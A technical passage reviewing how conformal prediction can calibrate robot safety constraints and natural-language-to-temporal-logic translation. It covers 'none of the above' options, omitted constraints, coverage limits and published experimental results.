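For safety constraints, including one correct answer in the set is not enough. Suppose the list includes the correct constraint "do not set the cup down on the keyboard" but omits the one about carrying water above the laptop. A set with only the keyboard constraint counts as a success under KnowNo's rule because it contains a correct answer. For constraints, the extra option would need to mean "this list is incomplete". Both that option and the keyboard constraint would then be correct, and the score that Yuan and colleagues use would require the set to include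 both.

### Giving "none of the above" a sensible probability

Yuan and colleagues found that a vision-language model is overconfident if it simply rates the options. Suppose the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten sampled movements use the right-hand hole. A direct question puts nearly all the probability on that hole. The team instead prompts the model to list the user's possible intentions θ and estimate how likely each one is. The model then rates the options separately for each intention, and software combines the ratings:

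f(x)_y = Σ_θ P(y | θ, outcomes) · P(θ | instruction).

If the model assigns a 10% probability to the user being left-handed, and none of the samples uses the left-hand hole, then most of that 10% goes to "none of the above". The same idea could work for constraints. The model would first list possible hazards, then check whether the candidate constraints address each one. This would catch hazards that the candidates miss but the model can list, though not hazards that the model fails to list.

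The team tested the system on a simulated task and two real ones, placing a cup in a bin and inserting a block into a hole. They used 80 instructions for calibration and 40 for testing, half of them ambiguous, and aimed for 85% coverage. They report that conformal prediction with this score met that target. Results were worse when the model reasoned step by step before rating the options, and the robot then often asked about nearly everything. Probabilities the model stated in words worked better than its token probabilities, which favoured certain options regardless of the scene.

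The success rates on the real robot, each from 20 trials, were as follows.

| Method | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear instruction | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control policy alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| With an uncalibrated model choosing | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| Calibrated, with questions and retraining | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

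Success here means that the robot completed the task, so a justified request for help does not count. The rate of wrong movements is a more informative measure of safety. When instructions about the cup were ambiguous, the uncalibrated system chose a wrong movement in 40% of trials and the calibrated system in 10%. The calibrated system also rightly asked for physical help in 25% of trials. After retraining, it no longer asked for such help and its success rate rose to 80%, but its rate of wrong movements also rose, to 20%. This increase in wrong movements was from two trials to four, so it may be chance.

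The guarantee also assumes that the world model's predictions are correct and accurately described. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower success in simulation and on the block task to the difficulty of predicting movements that involve precise contact.

Unlike Ren and colleagues, they report coverage separately for scenes where none of the movements the policy offered would work, but they had few such scenes. In each of the simulated and real test sets that they break down, the policy failed to offer a correct placing movement for 5 of the 20 clear instructions. Even if the prediction set included "none of the above" in all five, the true coverage for such scenes could be as low as 55% (at 95% confidence).

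The number of ambiguous instructions probably also raised coverage for these scenes. When two options are correct, at least one has a probability of 0.5 or less, so the score is at least 0.5. Nearly all the ambiguous calibration scenes scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and nearly all the others scored below 0.5. Since half the scenes were ambiguous, the threshold for 85% coverage had to fall between 0.5 and 0.7. A threshold in that range keeps "none of the above" whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.5. If users gave clearer instructions, the threshold would be stricter and might exclude the option more often.

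### How average coverage can hide omissions

The coverage guarantee can hold even if the prediction sets never include the "not listed" option, E. Suppose E is the correct answer in 8% of scenes and the target coverage is 85%. Sets that never include E still reach the target if they contain the correct answer in 92.4% of the other scenes, because 0.92 × 0.924 ≈ 0.85.

This can easily happen in practice. Suppose eight of 100 calibration scenes have the label E, and the model never gives E a probability above 0.05. Those eight scenes then have scores of at least 0.95. If the other 92 scores are all lower, the omissions take the top eight ranks. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈101 × 0.85⌉ = 86, which comes from one of the other 92 scenes. The eight omissions therefore fall within the 15% error allowance.

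More generally, let π be the share of scenes where E is correct. If π is no greater than α, the prediction sets can leave out E in all of those scenes and still meet the target. If π is greater than α, the sets must include E in at least a fraction 1 − α/π of them. Lowering α to 5% in the example would guarantee only 37.5% coverage of omissions and would make the sets larger in every scene. In Yuan and colleagues' simulated task, no placing movement was correct for 9 of the 40 clear calibration instructions. Those nine are about 11% of the calibration set, so the sets could have missed all of them and stayed within the 15% error allowance.

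When the model misses an omission, the result depends on the size of the set. If the set contains several constraints, the robot asks a person, who may notice that all of them are wrong or that something is missing. If it contains only the keyboard constraint, the robot enforces that constraint and moves without asking. A confident model that usually assigns E little probability is therefore the most dangerous, because it produces many sets with a single member.

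*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) shows how large the gap between average and individual coverage can become. It studied three families of vision-language models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by matching it with text labels. The task was object recognition, with no robot and no "not listed" label. Each model was calibrated on photographs from 1,000 classes with a 90% coverage target, then tested on sketches of the same classes.

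Average coverage was slightly too low, at about 86%, but coverage was below 70% for between 10% and 12% of the classes and zero for the worst. Chance does not explain these low values, because with 50 test images per class and true coverage of 90%, hardly any class would fall below 70%.

The change from photographs to sketches breaks exchangeability, which might explain part of the gap. However, Sharma and Dutta also calibrated and tested CLIP on photographs of 196 types of car, without any such change. Average coverage met the 90% target exactly, but coverage for the worst type was 18%. Of the three model families, those that recognised the cars more accurately did better on them, and in the sketch test the classes with low coverage were mostly those that the model recognised badly. If a model is bad at recognising omissions, E is likely to have low coverage too.

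Raising the overall coverage target makes prediction sets larger and can still leave some classes poorly covered. Even with a target of 99.9% on the sketches, CLIP's worst class had only 31% coverage, and the average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels.

Average coverage also treats all errors as equally bad. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) criticises KnowNo's guarantee for covering sets of labels without considering the costs of the resulting actions. It instead assigns a cost to each mistake, such as 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 1 for an unnecessary question about a clear one, and the robot picks the response with the lowest expected cost. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot executes it under these costs only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. In tests on written instructions, the method executed none of 142 unsafe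 ones. But it relies on accurate probabilities, whereas conformal prediction gives valid coverage without them.

### Calibrating omissions separately

Engineers can keep E from being neglected by giving it its own threshold. They divide the calibration scenes into those where the correct answer was on the list and those labelled E. For the n scenes labelled E, they compute the scores 1 − f(x)_E and use the ⌈(n+1)(1−α_E)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where α_E is the error rate they will accept on these scenes. The robot includes E in the prediction set whenever E's score is at or below this threshold. The engineers use the other scenes to set the threshold for the ordinary candidates.

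This is label-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian calibration. Among scenes where E is correct, the new scene is exchangeable with the calibration scenes that have the same label. The usual argument then gives

P(E ∈ C(X) | Y′ = E) ≥ 1 − α_E.

Treating the other four options as one group makes sense because, unlike E, each refers to a different constraint in every scene. A separate threshold for option B, for example, would mean little.

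The separate guarantee also still holds if omissions become more common, for example because the robot moves to a house where 20% of the lists lack the right constraint. It no longer applies if the omissions differ in kind from those in the calibration set, such as when the new house contains a type of hazard that the old scenes did not. Thresholds can transfer badly in practice. For Sharma and Dutta's models, the thresholds each class needed for photographs were almost unrelated to those it needed for sketches.

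Separate calibration requires more labelled data. For 95% coverage of omissions, engineers need at least 19 scenes labelled E. With 18, the rank is ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is infinite and the robot would always ask before acting. With 19, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, and the threshold is the largest score.

If E is correct in 8% of scenes, collecting 19 examples takes about 238 labelled scenes on average. Nineteen is a bare minimum, since there is a 38% chance that the true coverage for a particular set of 19 is below 95%. To be 99% sure of reaching 95% coverage, as KnowNo's guarantee would require, engineers need 90 examples, or about 1,125 labelled scenes.

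That number may be feasible, since Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step scenes in about an hour and a half. Labelling constraints would be slower, because someone has to think of the missing constraint before marking a list as incomplete.

Sharma and Dutta tried the same remedy with labelled sketches. With five or fewer sketches per class, the thresholds were infinite, so every prediction set contained all 1,000 labels. With 15 per class, the worst class reached only 50% to 55% coverage. This is consistent with the guarantee, because coverage varies around the target from class to class, and the worst of 1,000 classes will be far below it. This would be much less of a problem for a robot with a single E class.

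### Do models choose "not listed" when they should?

Separate calibration ensures coverage of omissions however badly the model scores E, but it can't ensure that the robot remains useful. If the probability of E were noise, the robot would have to include E in 95% of scenes to catch 95% of omissions, so it would ask a question nearly every time. To avoid this, the model has to give E a clearly higher probability when the list lacks the right answer than when it contains it.

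Many models are poor at choosing a "not listed" option when it is correct. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions about videos and added "None of the above". On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the new option 60.6% of the time, GPT-4o 31.0%, and the open-weight models between 3.2% and 40.6%. The models were almost as confident in a wrong answer as they had been in the right one. Including the option does help, because without it the models almost never pointed out that all the answers were wrong.

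These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. When Wang, Lin and colleagues told Qwen3-VL to check each option against the video before answering, it chose "None of the above" in 48.2% of cases, up from 17.4%. The average reply also grew from about 8 tokens to over 1,000, and generating that many could be too slow for a robot that has to decide quickly.

The plausibility of the wrong options also matters. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models that specialise in choosing from lists of text options. When every option was drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models selected "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of cases. When the wrong options belonged to the question, the rate was 79% to 88% on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and only 7% to 37% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A vision-language model that writes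 its own candidate constraints will write plausible ones, so the robot faces the harder version of this test.

When the same model writes the list and then judges it, real omissions are probably harder to detect than those in the video experiment. In that experiment, models were more likely to choose "None of the above" if they had answered the original question correctly, apparently because it is easier to notice that an answer is missing if you know it. But a robot's list usually omits a constraint because the model did not think of it.

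This also means that the 19 or 90 calibration scenes with the label E have to be ones where the model itself left out the correct constraint. Engineers could create more scenes with that label by deleting the correct constraint from complete lists, but the model generated that constraint, so it would probably detect the gap more often than it detects real omissions. The threshold for E would then be too strict, and coverage of real omissions would fall below the target.

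A better score for E might come from a separate question. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested models on unanswerable questions about images. On one category of images, GPT-4o declined to answer 57.1% of the time when it saw a list of options, and 89.2% when it did not. Before showing the model the candidate list, a robot could ask it, or preferably a different model, what hazards the scene contains. The share of those hazards that the list fails to address could then serve as the score for E. Conformal prediction accepts any score, so this would not weaken the guarantee as long as the engineers calibrate with the same procedure. Some sampling methods instead estimate the probability of an "everything else" label from how often new answers appear, without asking a model about E.

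## Building a formal constraint through a series of calibrated choices

A language model can build a constraint symbol by symbol in a formal language instead of proposing it whole. At each step it chooses among a few operators and object names, which is easier than choosing among sentences. But every extra step is another chance to omit the right answer.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for conditions on how a situation unfolds over time. Its basic units are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment, such as holding_water (the robot is holding the cup of water) and above_laptop (the gripper is above the laptop). The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". The main temporal operators are □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually") and 𝒰 ("until"). The constraint about the cup and the laptop becomes

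□¬(holding_water ∧ above_laptop),

which means that the robot must never hold the water and be above the laptop at the same moment. Adding "∧ ◇at_sink" would also require it to reach the sink at some point.

A planner can search for a sequence of actions that satisfies the whole formula. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that the resulting plan is correct only relative to the translated formula, the link between the formula's propositions and real objects, and the modelled actions. An error in the translation therefore carries over into the plan.

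### Choosing one symbol at a time

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates a person's instruction into LTL with a chosen success rate. The system receives the instruction and a list of the robot's skills, such as "move to" and "pick up". It has no list of objects, so the model takes their names from the instruction. For "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", the correct formula is ◇(p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd)), where p_red_box means that the robot picks up the box and pd means that it puts down what it is carrying.

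1. The prompt contains the rules of the language, worked examples, the instruction and the formula so far. It asks a language model for the next symbol only, or for a slash if the formula is complete.
2. Software sends this prompt ten times and discards invalid answers, such as unknown operators, badly formed propositions and replies with several symbols.
3. It merges propositions that mean the same thing, such as "box_1" and "package_1". Their numbers must match, and the similarity of their word vectors must reach 0.75. Each symbol's frequency is its share of the valid answers.
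4. The prediction set keeps every symbol with a frequency of at least 1 − q̂. If only one remains, software adds it to the formula.
5. If several remain, a second language model answers the same question in the same way, and software keeps the symbols that appear in both models' sets. If there is still more than one, the user chooses.
6. If no symbol remains, or the user finds that none of those on offer is right, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

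The paper gives an example with five samples for the symbol after "◇(". The model outputs p_red_box twice, and p_red_package, p_green_bottle and the malformed "pre%blocks" once each. Software discards the malformed output and counts p_red_package as p_red_box, so the red box has a frequency of 0.75 and the green bottle 0.25. A threshold of q̂ = 0.5 would keep only the box, while q̂ = 0.8 would keep both and call the second model.

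Each prompt depends on the earlier answers, so the steps within one formula are not exchangeable. Whole instructions are, so Sundarsingh and colleagues give each calibration instruction a single score, based on its worst step, much as KnowNo does for multi-step tasks. If y_k is the correct symbol at step k and F_ψ(y_k) is its frequency among the answers of model ψ, the score is

s = 1 − min_k min_ψ F_ψ(y_k).

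The minimum is taken over both models and every step. During calibration, the prompt always contains the correct formula up to that point, even if the models answered an earlier step wrongly. The threshold q̂ is the score at the usual rank.

### The guarantee and the results

For a new instruction ξ and the formula φ that the system produces, the guarantee is

P(φ is equivalent to ξ) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration instructions and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the number of samples and the merging rule stay the same. The user must also pick the right symbol whenever it is among the options. This would be hard for someone who has never seen LTL, so a household robot would have to explain the choice between □ and ◇ in ordinary words.

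The team wrote 1,000 instructions about moving objects, visiting places and taking pictures. GPT-4o was the main model and DeepSeek v3 was the second. For each target, they calibrated on 200 instructions and tested on 20, and repeated this ten times.

| Target | Models | Correct formulas | Steps needing the user | Formulas needing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Both | 94.44% | 0% | 0% |
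| 97% | Both | 96.77% | 0.279% | 2.5% |
| 99% | Both | 99.24% | 0.378% | 4% |
| 95% | GPT-4o only | 95.33% | 3.41% | 30% |
| 97% | GPT-4o only | 97% | 4.03% | 36% |
| 99% | GPT-4o only | 98.2% | 7.43% | 36.5% |

The success rates are close to their targets, and the small shortfalls could be due to chance. The second model mainly reduces the number of questions the user has to answer. In a separate test on 182 instructions, always using GPT-4o's most frequent answer produced the correct formula 87.4% of the time. Many of the models' mistakes were misplaced parentheses. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o put □monument_3 outside the parentheses, which requires the robot to be at the monument from the start.

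Newer models still make enough errors for calibration to be useful. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra translate 678 instructions from the same project in one go. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.0% right and GPT-6 Astra got 88.5%. Some of the errors may be disputable, because a few instructions have two reasonable readings and the dataset accepts only one.

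### When the right symbol never comes up

If all ten samples at some step of a calibration instruction lack the correct symbol, the engineers type the symbol in and give it a frequency of 0, so the whole instruction has a score of 1. They keep the instruction in the calibration set, which preserves exchangeability. An omission by either model results in a score of 1, even though the robot consults the second model only when the first is uncertain.

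As long as q̂ is below 1, the proof counts omissions on new instructions as failures within the permitted error rate α. The difficulty arises when omissions are common enough to push q̂ to 1. With 200 calibration instructions, this happens when at least ten have an omission at a 95% target, six at 97%, or only two at 99%.

At q̂ = 1, a symbol needs a frequency of at least 0, so the prediction set contains all possible outputs, as Sundarsingh and colleagues note. This includes symbols that no model sampled, but their algorithm builds the set only from sampled symbols. In the proof, an unsampled symbol therefore counts as covered even though the robot cannot offer it, so the stated guarantee no longer holds for the system as it runs.

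GPT-4o must have rarely omitted a correct symbol in the main experiment. At the 99% target, 99.24% of the formulas were correct, which is possible only if GPT-4o sampled every correct symbol in at least that share of the tests. This makes sense because the language has few operators and the instruction contains the object names. The team also tested instructions about communication, conversation and exploration with the same calibration set. Success fell to 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5% for the three targets, mostly because the correct symbol was missing from one or both models' prediction sets.

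As with KnowNo, omitting the correct option triggers no question when the prediction set has only one member. If all ten samples give touching_laptop instead of above_laptop, the finished formula lets the robot carry the water over the laptop as long as it doesn't touch the laptop.

### How omissions accumulate

Suppose a robot builds the formula about the laptop in three steps. It chooses the pattern "never both A and B", then holding_water for A, then above_laptop for B. At each step, the model's samples lack the right answer 3% of the time. If these omissions are independent, the probability of at least one is

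1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7%.

Without independence, the figure could range from 3%, if the same scenes have omissions at every step, to 9%, if no scene has more than one omission.

*ConformalNL2LTL* would need eight steps for this formula, because each parenthesis and the final slash are separate choices. If each step omitted the right symbol 3% of the time, the omission rate for the whole formula would be 21.6%. Lowering that to 3% would require a rate below 0.4% per step. In practice the risk varies between steps, since a closing parenthesis is easier to predict than the name of a hazard.

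Omissions also raise the calibration threshold in the three-step version. Among 200 calibration scenes, about 17 would contain an omission and have a score of 1. At a 90% target, the threshold is the score at rank 181, so 19 scenes rank above it. About 17 of those are omissions, which puts the threshold close to the highest of the other scores. Prediction sets therefore grow, and the user has to answer more questions. At a 95% target, the threshold reaches 1 and the robot keeps every symbol it sampled, but it can still build the right formula in at most 91.3% of scenes.

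Calibration errors can also accumulate if engineers calibrate each step separately. Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2023) tested step-by-step calibration in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, using models that add numbers and predict the products of chemical reactions, not robots. In the addition task, 95% coverage at each of five steps guaranteed only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% for the whole answer, and measured coverage was 82%. For chemical formulas of up to 50 steps, even 99% per step guaranteed only about 60%. Scoring each robot instruction by its worst step avoids this loss because α then applies to the whole constraint, but it does not address omissions.

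### Accepting or withholding a whole formula

In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) present a system that accepts or withholds a complete formula written by any translator, instead of building a prediction set. They tested it on LTL and two richer languages: signal temporal logic, which adds time limits, and SpaTiaL, which adds spatial relations such as "above".

The decision depends on two checks of meaning. For the first, GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 rates how well the result agrees with the original instruction on several aspects, such as logical structure and timing. The back-translation score, S_bt, is one minus the average agreement. A formula with invalid syntax automatically scores 1.

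The other check runs the translator five times and groups equivalent formulas. Its score, S_sc, is one minus the share of formulas in the largest group, so it is 0 when all five are equivalent. The system averages S_bt and S_sc and accepts the formula if the average is at or below a threshold τ.

One instruction, for example, required that whenever one condition held, another hold throughout the next 3 to 12 time units. The translator attached the time limit to the wrong operator, so the rule applied only when the first condition held between times 3 and 12. The back-translation reproduced this mistake in plain English. GPT-5.4 scored the back-translation's time constraints 40 out of 100, and the system withheld the formula.

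To set τ, the engineers take n calibration instructions with known correct formulas and mark each translation as right or wrong. They choose the largest τ for which

(number of wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, this guarantees

P(the formula is accepted and wrong) ≤ α.

The guarantee limits to α the probability that a translation is both accepted and wrong, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher than α. Withholding every formula would also satisfy it. With α set to 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of the translations into signal temporal logic, so up to 29% of the accepted ones could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

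Wang, Luo and colleagues divided the instructions for each language into three levels of difficulty, with 200 calibration and 150 test examples per level, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. For signal temporal logic, GPT-5.2 got 42% to 55% of the formulas wrong across the levels. With the limit on accepted errors set at 10%, the actual rate was 6.9% to 9.7%. With an ordinary conformal threshold on the same scores, the rate was 33% to 37%, because that threshold is set to keep correct answers and does not limit how many wrong ones it accepts.

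The share of formulas the system accepts depends heavily on the translator. A fine-tuned Llama model got about 15% of its SpaTiaL formulas wrong, and the system accepted 88.9% of all its formulas at the 10% limit. GPT-5.2 got 50% to 65% of LTL cases wrong. With all three levels calibrated together, the system could not certify a 10% limit and withheld every formula.

This proof still holds when the translator never samples the correct formula. The calibration example stays in the set and counts as an error, with the score of its wrong formula. More omissions therefore mean the system accepts fewer formulas, but the limit on accepted errors still holds.

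However, as with the "not listed" option, the limit may be loose enough to let every omission through. In the three-step example, omissions make about 17 of 200 formulas wrong. A 10% limit allows up to 19 wrong formulas, so the system can accept all 200 if there are no other errors. A 5% limit allows only nine, so the system must tell some of the wrong formulas from the right ones.

That is hardest when the translator is consistently wrong. When the samples agreed on a translation into signal temporal logic, it was incorrect 37.5% of the time. When a wrong formula was compared with a right one, back-translation gave the wrong one a worse score only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

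The system also screens out instructions that look unlike the calibration set. When the team calibrated on medium formulas and tested on hard ones, the screen cut the share of instructions that led to accepted errors from 12.3% to 7.6%. When they calibrated on hard formulas and tested on medium ones, the share stayed at 15.1%.

### Valid formulas and unmentioned hazards

Building a formula through small choices can rule out some errors completely. Schön and colleagues' translator starts from the outermost operator and works inward, filling all the open positions at each level from a list of options. It gives every operator the right number of arguments, so the formula is always valid, though a misplaced operator can still give it the wrong meaning. The list always includes every operator, so only propositions can be missing. A simple rule takes the propositions from the instruction, and it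 found all the necessary ones for 98.2% of the 678 instructions. The team did not add conformal prediction, but a calibrated version of this translator would have far fewer omissions to handle.

Their faster translator fills in templates with the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether the robot must never go to a certain place. It can express all but four of the 678 correct formulas. One of the four is □¬(house_4 ∧ p_bottle_2), which forbids being at house 4 while picking up bottle 2. This formula has the same form as the constraint about the cup and the laptop, so engineers who want such constraints would have to add a template for them.

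All these systems translate what a person said, so they miss any hazard that nobody mentions, as Feng and colleagues' templates do. A perfect translation of "Take the cup of water to the sink" contains nothing about the laptop, yet *ConformalNL2LTL* would count it as a success and *SCP-NL2TL*'s back-translation would match the instruction.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, use the scene to derive constraints instead. A designer writes general rules in advance, and a language model combines them with a map of nearby objects to produce LTL constraints. A rule about liquids and electronics could then lead to the formula about the laptop without anyone mentioning the laptop. Software checks the robot's plan against the constraints, but safety still depends on the model inferring the right ones.

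One could also apply symbol-by-symbol calibration to this task, with labelled scenes in place of instructions. The most important decision would be when to end the formula, because ending it with a slash where another "∧" should follow leaves out a constraint. Calibrating that decision would require people to label every hazard in each calibration scene.

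## The limit that omissions place on coverage

When a robot takes its prediction set from a candidate list, the correct constraint can go missing in two ways. The model may never have listed it, or calibration may have removed it. If π is the omission rate, then

coverage = P(listed) × P(kept | listed) = (1 − π) × P(kept | listed).

The second factor is at most 1, so coverage cannot exceed 1 − π, whatever threshold the engineers choose. A "not listed" option doesn't raise this limit, because it doesn't supply the missing constraint.

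Suppose the list lacks the correct constraint in 8% of scenes and the target coverage is 90%. The threshold must then keep the correct constraint in 0.90/0.92 ≈ 97.8% of the remaining scenes, so it can exclude it in only 2.2% of them instead of the usual 10%. In general, if α is the allowed error rate and π is the fraction of scenes where the list omits the correct constraint, the threshold can exclude it in at most (α − π)/(1 − π) of the remaining scenes. This limit falls to zero as π approaches α.

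| Omission rate | Highest possible coverage | How often a listed answer must survive for 90% coverage | Coverage if it survives 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 4% | 96% | 93.8% | 86.4% |
| 8% | 92% | 97.8% | 82.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 81% |
| 15% | 85% | impossible | 76.5% |

The third column matters for how useful the robot is. In the last few per cent of scenes, the model listed the correct constraint but gave it a very low probability. Keeping that constraint requires a loose threshold in every scene, so the robot also keeps many wrong constraints and takes more needless detours. The omission rate may well be above 10%. If lists missed hazards as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in *IS-Bench*, about a third of the time, no threshold could give more than about 66% coverage.

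### Calibration scenes whose list lacks the answer

A person labels every calibration scene, so the engineers know which scenes have candidate lists with omissions. They can drop those scenes or give them an infinite score. Suppose 16 of 200 calibration scenes have omissions.

Dropping the 16 scenes whose lists omit the correct constraint and calibrating on the other 184 at 90% sets the threshold at the score with rank ⌈185 × 0.9⌉ = 167. The guarantee holds, but only for new scenes whose list contains the correct constraint. Over all scenes, coverage is about 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8%. Coverage therefore fails in about 17% of scenes instead of the documented 10%, and the robot cannot tell which scenes the guarantee excludes.

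The alternative is to keep the 16 scenes. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach for language models that answer questions. It samples several answers per question and sets the score to infinity if none is correct, because dropping such questions would change the calibration distribution.

With 200 scenes and a 90% target, the threshold is the score at rank ⌈201 × 0.9⌉ = 181. The 16 infinite scores rank highest, so rank 181 is near the top of the 184 finite scores. The robot now keeps the correct constraint in about 98% of the scenes whose candidate list includes it. Dropping the 16 scenes and calibrating the rest at 97.8% would give the same threshold, since ⌈185 × 0.978⌉ is also 181, but the engineers would have had to work out that stricter level themselves.

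Now suppose 24 of the 200 scenes (12%) have omissions, which is above α. Only 176 scores are finite, so the score at rank 181 is infinite. The robot then keeps every candidate on every list, but its coverage is still only about 88%. The formal guarantee counts omissions as successes, as in *ConformalNL2LTL* when the threshold reached 1.

In general, if k of the N calibration scenes have omissions, the threshold is finite exactly when

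(k + 1)/(N + 1) ≤ α.

With 200 calibration scenes and α = 10%, the threshold is finite only if k, the number of scenes with omissions, is at most 19. But k varies by chance from one calibration set to the next. If the true omission rate is 8%, about 18% of calibration sets will contain 20 or more omissions, and the robot will keep whole lists when it could have kept less. The opposite error is worse because it gives engineers no warning. If the true rate is 12%, 90% coverage is impossible, but about 16% of calibration sets will contain 19 or fewer omissions and still produce a finite threshold.

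### The minimum achievable risk

In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) check whether the target coverage is achievable before they calibrate. Their method applies to written questions with open-ended answers.

1. For each of n calibration questions, sample 20 answers from the model. Let lᵢ be 1 if none of them is correct, and 0 otherwise.
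2. Compute the minimum achievable risk, α_min = Σlᵢ/(n + 1). This estimates the error that would remain if the prediction set contained every sampled answer.
3. Give each answer a reliability score F between 0 and 1. It combines the model's own uncertainty about the answer, the answer's similarity to the other samples, and the number of samples with the same meaning.
4. For a threshold λ, keep the answers with F ≥ 1 − λ. Choose the smallest λ for which (number of calibration questions left without a correct answer + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

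The theorem states that if the questions are exchangeable and α ≥ α_min, the prediction set contains a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α.

The condition is slightly too weak. The largest threshold, λ = 1, keeps every sampled answer, so the only questions left without a correct one are those with lᵢ = 1. Step 4 therefore has a solution only if (Σlᵢ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. The 1 added to the numerator allows for the new question also being an omission. Li and colleagues describe this allowance in their derivation but leave it out of the formula for α_min, and Wang, Kuang and colleagues use the same formula for their risk floor.

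With 20 omissions among 200 calibration scenes and a 90% target, α_min is 20/201 = 9.95%. This is below the 10% error rate that the target allows, so the theorem guarantees coverage. But Step 4 requires 21/201 = 10.45%, which is above 10%, so the threshold that the proof relies on does not exist. Engineers can fix this by adding 1 to the count of omissions when they calculate α_min. This raises α_min by only 0.05 percentage points with the 2,000 calibration questions in the main experiments, so the problem would not have shown up there. With 20 robot scenes, it raises α_min by almost five points.

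Even the corrected condition checks only one calibration set. It is identical to the condition for a finite threshold with infinite scores, so it also passes about 16% of the time when the true omission rate is 12%. Passing it is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the target is achievable.

Li and colleagues tested the method on six sets of 4,000 questions, including medical and financial ones, with five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They split each set in half at random 100 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. Coverage typically fell short of the target when the target error was below α_min, and stayed close to the target or exceeded it when the target error was above α_min. Changing the components of F had little effect on coverage but changed the size of the prediction sets, so a better score cannot make up for an omission. Results were similar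 when they calibrated on a tenth of the questions instead of half.

### Separate limits for omissions and selection errors

Some methods state the error from omitted constraints separately from the error from a bad threshold, so engineers can see which one to work on. A better threshold cannot reduce omissions, and engineers cannot fix a bad threshold by improving the list of candidate constraints on its own.

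Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, first set a limit on the omission rate, such as 10%. They count the omissions among the calibration questions and compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true omission rate, which holds with 95% confidence. They then choose the smallest number of samples per question that brings this bound below the limit. If even the largest permitted number fails to do so, the method abstains and produces no prediction sets.

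The second stage drops the calibration questions with omissions and calibrates a filter on the rest, with its own error limit β. This is valid because the omission limit, ω, already accounts for the dropped questions. The total error is at most ω + β − ωβ. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, both limits were set to 5%, which gives a total limit of 9.75%. The measured error was between 7.7% and 8.9% for the five models tested. The filter's rule controls its error only on average over calibration sets, so the 95% confidence applies only to the omission stage.

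That confidence is hard to reach when the true omission rate is close to the limit. With 200 scenes, engineers can certify an omission rate below 10% only if they find at most 12 omissions. If the true rate is 8%, they would succeed with fewer than one in five calibration sets.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, instead use a bound that holds on average. If k of N calibration questions have omissions, they estimate the omission rate as (k + 1)/(N + 1). Because the questions are exchangeable, the new one is as likely to be an omission as any of the others, so its omission probability is the expected share of omissions among all N + 1. Nobody knows whether the new question is an omission, so they count it as one, which adds the 1 to k.

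For 16 omissions in 200 scenes, this formula gives (16 + 1)/(200 + 1) ≈ 8.5%, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 12%. Hu and colleagues present the lower figure as an advantage, and it is one for estimating the average. But the formula is high enough only on average over calibration sets. The Clopper–Pearson bound would be valid for 95% of calibration sets, which makes it more useful to an owner who has only one set.

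*MiRD*'s second stage keeps every calibration question. It scores each one by the model's uncertainty about the reference answer, which is defined even if the model never sampled that answer. In the experiments, this uncertainty is 1 minus the share of samples that have the same meaning as the reference answer, so an omitted answer gets the maximum score of 1. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − β)⌉. *MiRD* claims that, when the samples include a correct answer, the probability that the filter removes all the correct ones is at most β.

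The proof assumes that, when the new question has a correct sample, its score is exchangeable with all the calibration scores. This can't be exactly true if there are omissions, because an omitted answer scores 1 and a sampled one always scores less. Hu and colleagues give a second argument that avoids this problem. A threshold computed only from the questions without omissions is valid for new questions of the same kind. Adding the omissions' scores of 1 can raise that threshold but never lower it, so the filter removes no more correct answers than it would with the original threshold.

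The limit on total error is β + (1 − β) × (omission estimate). It is valid but loose, because the method allows for omissions twice, once in the omission estimate and again in the threshold. For the 200 scenes with 16 omissions, setting β to 10% puts the threshold at the score at rank 181, the same as with infinite scores, so total coverage is about 90%. The formula guarantees only 82.4%. To guarantee 90%, engineers would have to lower β to about 1.7%. The threshold would then be the score at rank 198, which belongs to an omission, so the robot would keep every candidate.

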